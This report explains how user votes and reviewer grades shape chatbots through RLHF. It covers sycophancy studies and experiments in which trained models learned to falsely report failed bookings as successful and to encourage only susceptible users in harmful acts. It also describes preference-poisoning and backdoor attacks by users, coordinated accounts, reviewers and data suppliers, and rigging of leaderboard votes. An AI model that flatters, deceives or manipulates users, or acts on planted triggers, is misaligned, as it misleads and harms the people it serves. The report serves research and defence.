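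### How strongly raters favour agreement

Anthropic researchers looked for this bias in human judgements well before the GPT-4o incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) began by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the models often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

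"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human feedback could be a cause of sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated each feature's effect on people's choices, holding the others constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

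Training can amplify even a preference that small. By the formula in the first section, a 56% majority raises the odds of the preferred answer about elevenfold when β = 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a truthful one. It preferred the agreeable answer to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable answer 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts. The gap between the two kinds of correction suggests that part of the model's apparent preference for flattery is a preference against curt replies.

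Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy declined. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the human ratings used in reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

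Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. They used questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeable answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

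Their mathematics also shows that a simple majority of raters does not settle which way training pushes. What matters is the average of the log-odds, so strong preferences count for more. Suppose raters favour the agreeable answer by 55 to 45 in nine out of ten comparisons, and the correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth:

0.9 × ln(55/45) + 0.1 × ln(5/95) ≈ 0.18 − 0.29 = −0.11

The result is negative, so the reward favours corrections even though agreement wins most comparisons. A few cases where raters clearly recognise a harmful answer can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for a pleasant one.

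The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with false claims before training. If training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.7, a model that agreed 1% of the time will agree about 2.7% of the time, while one that agreed 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when users rate answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistake that the question contains. Anyone who clicks thumbs-up in a chatbot is rating an answer to their own question.

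More recent work at Meta makes the overall bias look smaller and more dependent on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. They had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them, in three collections of human comparisons. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

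| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Paid crowd workers | Visitors to a public website | People in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Raters often rewarded agreement where it was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, however, visitors clearly favoured answers that supported invalid moral claims. This should worry a company, because those visitors resemble a chatbot's own users more closely than the other raters do. But the three collections also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the table doesn't show that the raters alone caused the difference.

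### Models that manipulate susceptible users

An average can hide a small group of users who reward something much worse than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of training a model on such a group's votes. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on these votes with KTO, then repeated the cycle with new conversations.

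In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. Users reacted badly when told about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, therapy-like setting, users wanted to do harmful things, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that supported them. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged them.

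The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way, while the other 98% preferred responsible advice. The conversations contained clues about each user's character, so the model learned to encourage the 2% and treat the rest properly. Encouraging everyone would have lost votes from the majority, but encouraging only the minority won extra votes with almost no such loss. A paid reviewer is harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about who will grade its answer.

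Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, but it improved some test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking claims, but the assistant then learned to talk customers out of booking.

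These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to be exploitable. The results show that ordinary training on votes can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it and the model can recognise those users. They do not show how many real users would reward manipulation, or that any company's chatbot has learned to do this.

### How current models score

Whether today's models look sycophantic depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a sycophancy rate of zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method. The models were recent, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano, and the probes were simple, such as testing whether a model withdraws a correct answer when a user objects. But in a sample of ten posts from a forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's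 framing half the time. Ten posts are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that passing the simple probes is weak evidence of how a model will advise people on personal conflicts.

The largest comparison is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the same 30 decisions, such as how to invest or share money. Each decision came in two versions, with the user leaning in opposite directions. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The models took both sides of the same question, so the user being right can't explain the result.

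Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. But Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of language models found that sycophancy was one of three that had grown, according to the Russian journalist Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Nearly half of the weaknesses they tracked had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

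Models can also defer to users on factual questions. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (November 2026) reported on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back.

These scores cannot show how much of the sycophancy comes from users' votes, because the companies also train on grades from reviewers and automatic judges, and on text from the internet.

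### Whose preferences the model learns

Even if nobody wanted flattery, votes could still bias a model towards some groups of users. Suppose the online shop has 10,000 customers. Of these, 2,000 are business buyers who like terse replies full of order codes, and 8,000 are private customers who prefer a plain explanation. One business buyer in ten votes, but only one private customer in a hundred:

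business buyers: 2,000 × 0.10 = 200 votes

private customers: 8,000 × 0.01 = 80 votes

The business buyers make up 20% of customers but cast 71% of the votes, so the reward model will score replies as if most people preferred terse ones. Limiting each customer to one vote would not help, because nobody in this example voted twice. The shop could give private customers' votes more weight, but only if it knew which group each voter belonged to.

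Equal turnout would not solve the whole problem, because a reward model that gives each answer one score averages over people who disagree. Suppose 60% of customers prefer short replies, 40% prefer long ones, and the model starts by writing each kind half the time. At β = 0.1, training would lead it to write short replies about 98% of the time. The share of customers who got the kind of reply they preferred would rise from 50% to about 60%, which would look like progress, but the 40% who prefer long replies would almost always get short ones.

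A choice between two answers also doesn't show how much the difference matters. A customer who finds a long reply mildly tedious counts the same as one who can't follow the short version and misses the return deadline.

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. It said it would offer a choice of personalities and look for ways to include broader, "democratic" feedback. OpenAI's two accounts of the incident don't break down votes by country, language or frequency of use, so they don't show which users' tastes the update had followed.

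Adapting answers to each user avoids some of the averaging but can increase flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points when a profile of the user appeared directly before the question. Agreement also rose after a previous conversation that revealed someone's personality, even if that person was not the user. A long neutral text slightly lowered it. A setting such as "keep replies short" should be less risky than a profile because it contains no information about the user's beliefs.

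### How errors build up over repeated retraining

A deployed model influences its successor's training data because its answers affect who keeps using it and what they ask. Suppose half of 1,000 users enjoy flattery and half dislike it, and after each update 10% of the remaining users who dislike it leave. After five updates, 500 of the remaining 795 users, or 63%, enjoy flattery, so approval of flattering answers has risen even though nobody has changed their mind.

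Training can add to this. If each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5, a model that flatters 10% of the time will do so 14% of the time after one round, 20% after two and 87% after ten. This assumes each round uses the latest version as its reference model, so the penalty for drifting from the reference limits only the size of each step. If the company always measured drift from the original version, and the ratings stayed the same, the rate of flattery that scores best in training would remain at 14% however often it retrained.

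The longest experiment on repeated retraining used very small models. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), Kongsilp had models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights work on 30 tasks a day and retrain every night on the attempts judged successful. Success was judged by the true outcome, by the model itself, or by a separate model that read the user's reaction. There were 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

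Most runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the untrained model scored about 13 out of 100. When the model learned only from true successes, its score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When it judged its own work and could see the user's comments, its score in the year-long runs reached about 52 by day 6, fell back to near its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

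Feedback did the fastest damage when politeness was misread as success. In one experiment, some simulated customers thanked the assistant warmly for trying, then left without buying anything, and the model that classified their reactions marked these conversations as successful. Three of the five runs trained on such failures on the first night, and by the next day they scored between 0 and 3. They never recovered, because the assistant had stopped completing purchases and so produced almost nothing but more failures to train on.

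Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. But by day 60 their results had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The reader accepted only about two lessons a day, and it is unclear whether having so few caused the decline.

Even a careful reading of customer feedback can't reveal mistakes the customers didn't notice. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the database the assistant was changing, and they sincerely thanked it for tasks it had got wrong. Only 20% of the resulting training examples came from tasks it had done correctly. After training on them, the larger model's score across all tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on the correct examples also lowered the score, to 13%, perhaps because most of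 them came from one type of task.

Over two weeks in the shop, the runs that learned from more failures generally ended with lower scores. The correlation was strong but partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces more failures. The first night is better evidence, because every run started at about the same level. Among the 20 runs that relied on a separate reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended near zero. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

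These were real changes to real models, but the customers were simulated. Most of what the models gained or lost in the shop was also a single skill, completing a purchase, which a large commercial model would be less likely to forget. Evidence from live products covers less of the process:

| Evidence | Users | Retraining | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Real | One update | Flattery increased, and OpenAI withdrew the update |
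| Meta's heart reactions | Real | One round | Needless goodbyes increased |
| Cursor's Composer | Real | Continuous | Needless questions increased until staff changed the reward |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | Several rounds | Manipulation became more extreme |
| Kongsilp | Simulated | Up to 365 nights | Several kinds of run declined or collapsed |

Of these cases, Composer comes closest to showing an error growing in a live product, but staff stopped it. None shows a commercial model becoming more biased over many updates because its own earlier conversations had distorted the data. The flat trend that Conlon and Schwardmann found is some evidence that this has not happened across the industry. But companies test and correct their models between versions, so the trend doesn't show that an unsupervised loop would be safe.

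### The case for listening to users

Users know things that no reviewer can see, such as whether a refund arrived or an explanation made sense to them. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Refusals don't seem to be the main reason users complain. In the chat logs Liu and colleagues studied, refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as before praise.

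People may not want ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions, some after talking to a chatbot and some without one. The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever the person was already inclined to do. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. A version told to be more sycophantic did not detectably narrow the gap, and participants found that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

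*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a contrasting result. In experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which they discussed a real conflict from their own lives, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The two studies may be compatible, because people deciding how to invest had less reason to want reassurance than people who had fallen out with someone. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared an already flattering chatbot with a more flattering one, so users may like some agreement but dislike too much. If so, training on votes would make a blunt model more flattering and an extremely flattering one less so.

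Replacing users with a few experts brings in the experts' own tastes, and carefully written answers can mislead paid reviewers too. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between a correction and a persuasive answer that confirmed a misconception. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Automatic judges have a similar weakness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges told either to emphasise or to play down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with playing them down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so other instructions may do less harm.

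In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers were right and the trial users were wrong, but the trial users were few and had tried the model only briefly. After the full release, user feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days.

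## How an attacker can poison a model through feedback

Sincere votes can make a model flattering, but an attacker might also cast insincere votes to steer it toward a behavior they want. They might want a shopping assistant to recommend one brand, a coding assistant to write insecure code, or a chatbot to drop its safety rules whenever a message contains a certain word. What the attacker can achieve depends largely on which parts of a training example they control.

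| Attacker | Controls | Usually doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| One user | Their own messages and votes | The wording of the answers, or whether the company trains on them |
| Coordinated accounts | The same, many times over | The same |
| Paid reviewer | Grades that the company trusts more than votes, and sometimes written answers | Which conversations arrive, or how colleagues grade them |
| Insider or data supplier | Potentially whole training examples, or who reviews what | Tests and approvals that other people run |

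A hacker who breaks into a supplier of reviewers may end up with the same access as its staff.

### One user with a vote

Someone with an ordinary account can only reward or punish what the model has already written. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage such a user could still do. Their revised version of the paper reports both weak and strong results.

The attack works because users can influence what a model writes. The attacker leads the model to state a false claim in some answers but not in others, then gives the false ones a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down. The first step also works on large models. GPT-5 produced the attacker's text in 43% of trials, close to the 50% the researchers were aiming for. They did not retrain GPT-5, so this shows only that an attacker could get it to produce the text to vote on.

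They retrained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, and checked the results on another model of that size. They simulated a company's logs instead of attacking a real service. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. The main training method was KTO, which learns from single votes.

| False content | Chosen on multiple-choice tests | In open answers |
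|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag" | Rose from 5% to 51%, or 65% in a stronger version of the attack | Rarely appeared |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Rarely appeared |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The questions about wags offered two options. The weaker version of the attack took the model from almost never picking the false one to picking it about half the time, as it would by guessing at random. The stronger version, in which the poisoned conversations more closely resembled the test question, made the model pick the false option more than half the time. Scores on a short general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that tested only general ability would not notice the attack.

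The attack on financial news also worked when ordinary examples far outnumbered poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time. The untrained model did so 34% of the time, because small models tend to guess on questions like these.

But people rarely give a chatbot two options to choose from. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the false claims about wags and the markets mostly disappeared. They trained the model on sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, and it kept answering as it had before. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers to open questions. An attacker would need far more than one account to supply half of a company's training data.

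The training method also mattered. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about the invented animals on 11% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the result with KTO, although the KTO figures were much higher, at 51% and 65%.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between learning a preference and acting on it. Its experiments trained two models with DPO after altering 10% of the pairs to favour answers that were negative about AI. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO compares two answers without requiring the preferred one to become likely. If the attacker's answer stays at one chance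 in a million while its rival falls to one in a hundred million, the model has learned the preference but will almost never write that answer.

When Hillel and colleagues wrote false answers directly into the training data, which a user can't do, the model picked the false claim on 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new falsehoods, but a user who can only vote has much less influence over what it learns than someone who can write the examples.

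Insecure code was the exception. In 60% of open programming tasks, the model left out a check that the program is talking to the genuine server, which could let an eavesdropper read or alter the traffic. The researchers suggest that the attack worked better here because the model could already write such code, so the attack only had to make it more likely to do so. By the same logic, an attacker would find it easier to make the shop's assistant more generous with refunds than to make it treat a nonexistent voucher as real.

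### Many accounts working together

The MIT attack used 200 poisoned examples, which a single account could have supplied under InstructGPT's cap. A lower cap would only force the attacker to use more accounts.

Random selection can be more effective than a cap. Suppose a company receives 5 million votes a month and trains on 50,000 of them, picked at random. Only one vote in 100 gets in, so an attacker who wants 100 poisoned examples in the training set has to cast about 10,000 votes. The shop has far less data and keeps about two-thirds of its votes and grades after filtering. If its filter treated hostile votes like any others, the attacker would need only around 150 votes. A large company loses some of its advantage if it picks more examples from rare topics to cover them better, because the attacker can choose one of those topics.

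Coordination doesn't prove bad faith, either. If 500 customers agree on a forum to give a thumbs-down whenever the assistant quotes a new returns fee, their votes look like an attack, but the shop can also learn from them what those customers think.

Public leaderboards provide the closest thing to field evidence on coordinated votes. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes on pairs of answers. A high rank is valuable advertising. The votes also earn Arena money, because it sells AI companies analyses of their models based on users' feedback. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

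Arena hides the models' names, so an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed that an attacker could do this with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline copy of the site without bot protection, roughly a thousand votes for or against a chosen model were enough to change the ranking. That figure leaves out the many comparisons in which the chosen model doesn't appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) included those comparisons and found that moving up a single place took more than 10,000 interactions.

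Min and colleagues found a way to rig the rankings with fewer votes. Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, and fits all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models also shifts the position of the attacker's favoured model. For example, if a close rival loses to a third model, the rival's score drops and the favoured model may overtake it. Using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models, the team calculated that a few hundred extra votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, rigging lifted the model Phi-3-small by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes lifted it by one.

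Even fewer votes can change the ranking when models are close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* described research from MIT and IBM in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. The research measured how sensitive the ranking is and did not test an attack. The one exception among the platforms was MT-bench, where the researchers had to remove 2.74% of the votes.

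Both vote-rigging studies used real votes and Arena's real formula, but neither team interfered with the live ranking, and neither study shows that anyone else has. Min and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in September 2024, and the other team helped Arena's developers add protections. A leaderboard is also an easier target than a feedback loop because its results are public, so an attacker can see what the votes achieved and adjust. Someone voting on a chatbot's answers can't tell whether the company used the votes or when the next version will be ready.

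### A dishonest reviewer

A reviewer's grade is much more likely to reach the training set than a customer's vote. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is the classic study of what a dishonest reviewer could do. Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a secret trigger appears in a message. The trigger was meant to unlock harmful answers of every kind, while the model kept refusing harmful requests from anyone who didn't know it.

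In the imagined attack, a reviewer writes harmful requests that contain the trigger, sees two answers to each, and marks the more harmful one as better. The experiment simulated this by altering part of a public dataset from Anthropic and training Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer of two answers higher.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned conversations | Safer answer wins, no trigger | Safer answer wins, with trigger |
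|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Altering just 212 conversations was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model was as accurate as before, so it would have passed ordinary tests.

The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. Its backdoor worked only once the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, or around 2,100 conversations, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. A narrower backdoor, for requests about murder only, worked with 3%. During reinforcement learning, the attacker can no longer choose between answers, so the language model has to produce a harmful answer to a prompt containing the trigger before the corrupted reward model can reward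 it. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because honest reviewers disagree so often.

They considered 5% probably impractical, but that depends on the size of the workforce. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had shared the work equally, any two of them would have supplied 5% of the judgements. With 400 reviewers, it would take 20.

The scenario also gave the reviewer more freedom than many reviewers have. One person wrote the prompt and judged the answers, nobody checked the labels, and the company reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning. Project Lily's contractors grade other people's conversations, so a contractor couldn't add a trigger without help from a user.

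A reviewer can do without a trigger, though, and simply mark down every answer that recommends a certain brand. Agreement checks are poor at catching this. Suppose honest reviewers agree with each other on 80% of answers, and a dishonest one reverses every grade on a topic that makes up 5% of the work. That reviewer agrees with colleagues

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

of the time. In a check of 50 answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a drop of three points would go unnoticed. The company would have to compare the reviewers' grades topic by topic.

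### Insiders and data suppliers

A supplier can deliver finished training examples, each with a prompt, two answers and a verdict on which answer is better. Companies also train on public datasets that strangers have assembled.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether someone who slipped preference pairs into such a dataset could make a model promote or disparage a chosen subject. They tested six subjects, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, with both a positive and a negative slant on two datasets, for a total of 24 cases. The poisoned pairs contained well-written answers that mentioned the subject, and they made up between 1% and 5% of the preference pairs.

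The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases. A case counted as a success if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over three rounds of training and ended up in at least 10% of answers. When the slant was positive, 10 of the 12 models mentioned the name favourably in nearly every answer. A chatbot that praised Coca-Cola whatever the question would not pass a launch gate, so these results are better evidence that the method is strong than that the attack is usable. Negative slants were harder to plant, and in five cases the mentions stayed in 3% of answers or fewer.

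In these experiments, the researchers used the same poisoned dataset for supervised fine-tuning and for training the reward model. The fine-tuned model began to produce the answers the attacker wanted, and the reward model then scored them higher. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the answers, it rarely picked the poisoned ones unless most of the answers mentioned the name. Getting the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources is therefore a partial defence.

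*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of models, trained 22 open models with DPO after poisoning 3% or 5% of the preference pairs. In one test, the poisoning was meant to make the models mention a brand or political topic whenever a trigger appeared. The share of answers with a mention, averaged over four brands and topics, rose by less than one percentage point for the most resistant model and by 82 points for the most vulnerable.

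Larger models were not consistently more resistant to the attack. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the effect grew from 8 points at 0.5 billion weights to 78 points at 14 billion, then fell to 54 points at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it was 67 points at 7 billion weights and 12 points at 13 billion. When the attacker tried to make answers worse instead, helpfulness fell far more than honesty.

Fu and colleagues also tied bad behaviour to the date. They marked clean examples with the years 2022 and 2023 and poisoned ones with 2024 and 2025. The models then gave equally or almost equally unhelpful answers to prompts marked 2026 and 2027, which had not appeared in training. A company that tested such a model only with earlier dates would see nothing wrong.

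An insider may be able to skew the feedback without falsifying any of it, by choosing which reviewer grades which conversations. Suppose Ana grades refund conversations strictly and delivery conversations generously, and Ben does the opposite. A manager can make the assistant look bad by giving Ana the refunds and Ben the deliveries, or make it look good by swapping them. Either way, both reviewers do the same amount of work and give their honest opinions.

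In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) measured how such choices affect a model that predicts whether people would find a chatbot's answer unsafe. They used real judgements and kept each person's workload and the demographic mix of people judging each answer the same. They changed only who judged which answer, based on how each person had judged earlier ones. In the most extreme of four set-ups, the share of new answers that the model flagged as unsafe rose from about 16% to 72%. In the other three it rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and one of those increases could be due to chance.

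In a separate test with ratings of road hazards, an attacker could move the model's scores about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale. A company that checks only how many people graded each answer, and which groups they came from, would miss even the extreme case, which is clearly not typical. Assigning some of the grading by a fixed rule that ignores past grades narrowed the gap between the two road hazard models.

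### Why a flood of honest votes may not help

It seems natural to assume that honest users will drown out a few hostile ones. Suppose the shop has 10,000 votes and an attacker cast 100 of them, or 1%. If the hostile votes were spread across all subjects, they would hardly matter. But suppose they all concern one brand of kettle, on which only 20 honest customers voted. The attacker then has

100 / (100 + 20) ≈ 83%

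of the votes on that kettle. A million more honest votes about refunds would cut the attacker's overall share to 0.01% and leave the 83% exactly where it was. Only more honest votes about the kettle would reduce it, and the shop would need over 100 in total to outnumber the attacker.

This is the worst case, because a reward model doesn't treat each topic separately. It may learn from votes on other products that customers dislike exaggerated praise, which would lower its scores for the attacker's answers too. The experiments matter because simple arithmetic can't determine how far such lessons carry over.

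The diluted attack on financial news fits the kettle example. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They suggest that ordinary feedback on other subjects neither supports nor opposes the false claim.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. They pre-trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made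 up 0.00016% of the training text.

The attack in this study differs from poisoning through votes because it targeted pre-training and the attacker wrote all of the poisoned text. Souly and colleagues repeated the test in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to the feedback loop. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test preference tuning on votes. Further pre-training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors they planted, and they did not establish whether any would survive the post-training that a company does before release.

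Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite for RLHF, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. In their experiments, two rounds of reinforcement learning with 3% of the data poisoned produced a weaker backdoor than one round with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since seeing the same prompt twice is not the same as seeing two different ones. The two results may also differ because the training methods do. In supervised fine-tuning, each poisoned example shows the model exactly what to write, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce the harmful answer by chance before it can be rewarded for it.

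The tests in *PoisonBench* can't settle the matter, because Fu and colleagues varied the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and the share rose together. For one model, Llama-3-8B, they fitted this formula:

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

Here r is the poisoned share of the data and f is the share of answers that mention Tesla. The formula gives 0.06% without poison, 0.07% when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect, but for this model the formula suggests that small amounts have very little effect and that the effect grows sharply at higher amounts.

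Theoretical work also gives some reason to doubt that these attacks are easy. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds pairs to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them to mislead RLHF. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that an attacker who can only reverse existing verdicts has less control than one who can add new comparisons, and that the effect on the finished model is hard to predict.

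So percentages alone are a poor guide to safety, especially on topics that few people vote on. The evidence does not support a fixed number of hostile votes that would poison every model, so the figure of 250 cannot simply be carried over.

### Are commercial chatbots safer?

A commercial chatbot would probably be harder to poison than the models in these experiments, because companies filter their feedback, use much larger models, combine several rewards and test each version before release. Each of these helps, but gives less protection than it first appears to.

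Filters can catch crude attacks, such as bursts of identical votes. But Baumgärtner and colleagues found their poisoned answers so similar to the normal ones that they considered detection ineffective. Hostile verdicts are also hard to tell from honest disagreement, which is common even among paid reviewers. A filter strict enough to remove every unusual vote would also remove the rare, justified complaints.

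Nobody has shown that large models are safer from this kind of poisoning. The preference-poisoning experiments stop at 32 billion parameters, and among the models tested, larger size sometimes made poisoning harder and sometimes made it easier. A bigger model's knowledge of true facts might be harder to change, which would make it harder to plant inventions like the wag. But a bigger model would also know more kinds of insecure code that an attacker could reinforce.

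Mixed rewards probably give the most protection. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that training on rewards a program can check uses no human preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. But the insecure code in the MIT experiment did what the user had asked for, so it would have passed any test that checked only whether it worked.

Many companies also use AI judges. A judge trained on human verdicts can pass on the poison in them, even though it may seem independent of the users. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model trained on human labels graded the data for a larger one. As the poisoned share of those labels rose from 5% to 20%, the small model increasingly favoured harmful answers, so the larger model received worse training data.

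Tests before launch are good at catching a general decline in a model's performance, but they are much less likely to catch a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know, or a change in how favorably the model describes a single product, such as one kettle.

An attacker may also find it easier to influence a chatbot through the web pages it searches. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) drew attention to a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website about the US elections that one man runs with the help of AI. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. The chatbots found the site by searching the web, so no feedback or retraining was involved. Anyone who wants to influence chatbots' answers quickly would do better to publish web pages than to cast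 thousands of votes and wait for a new model. Poisoning has the advantage of lasting, however, because the company can't undo it by blocking a website.

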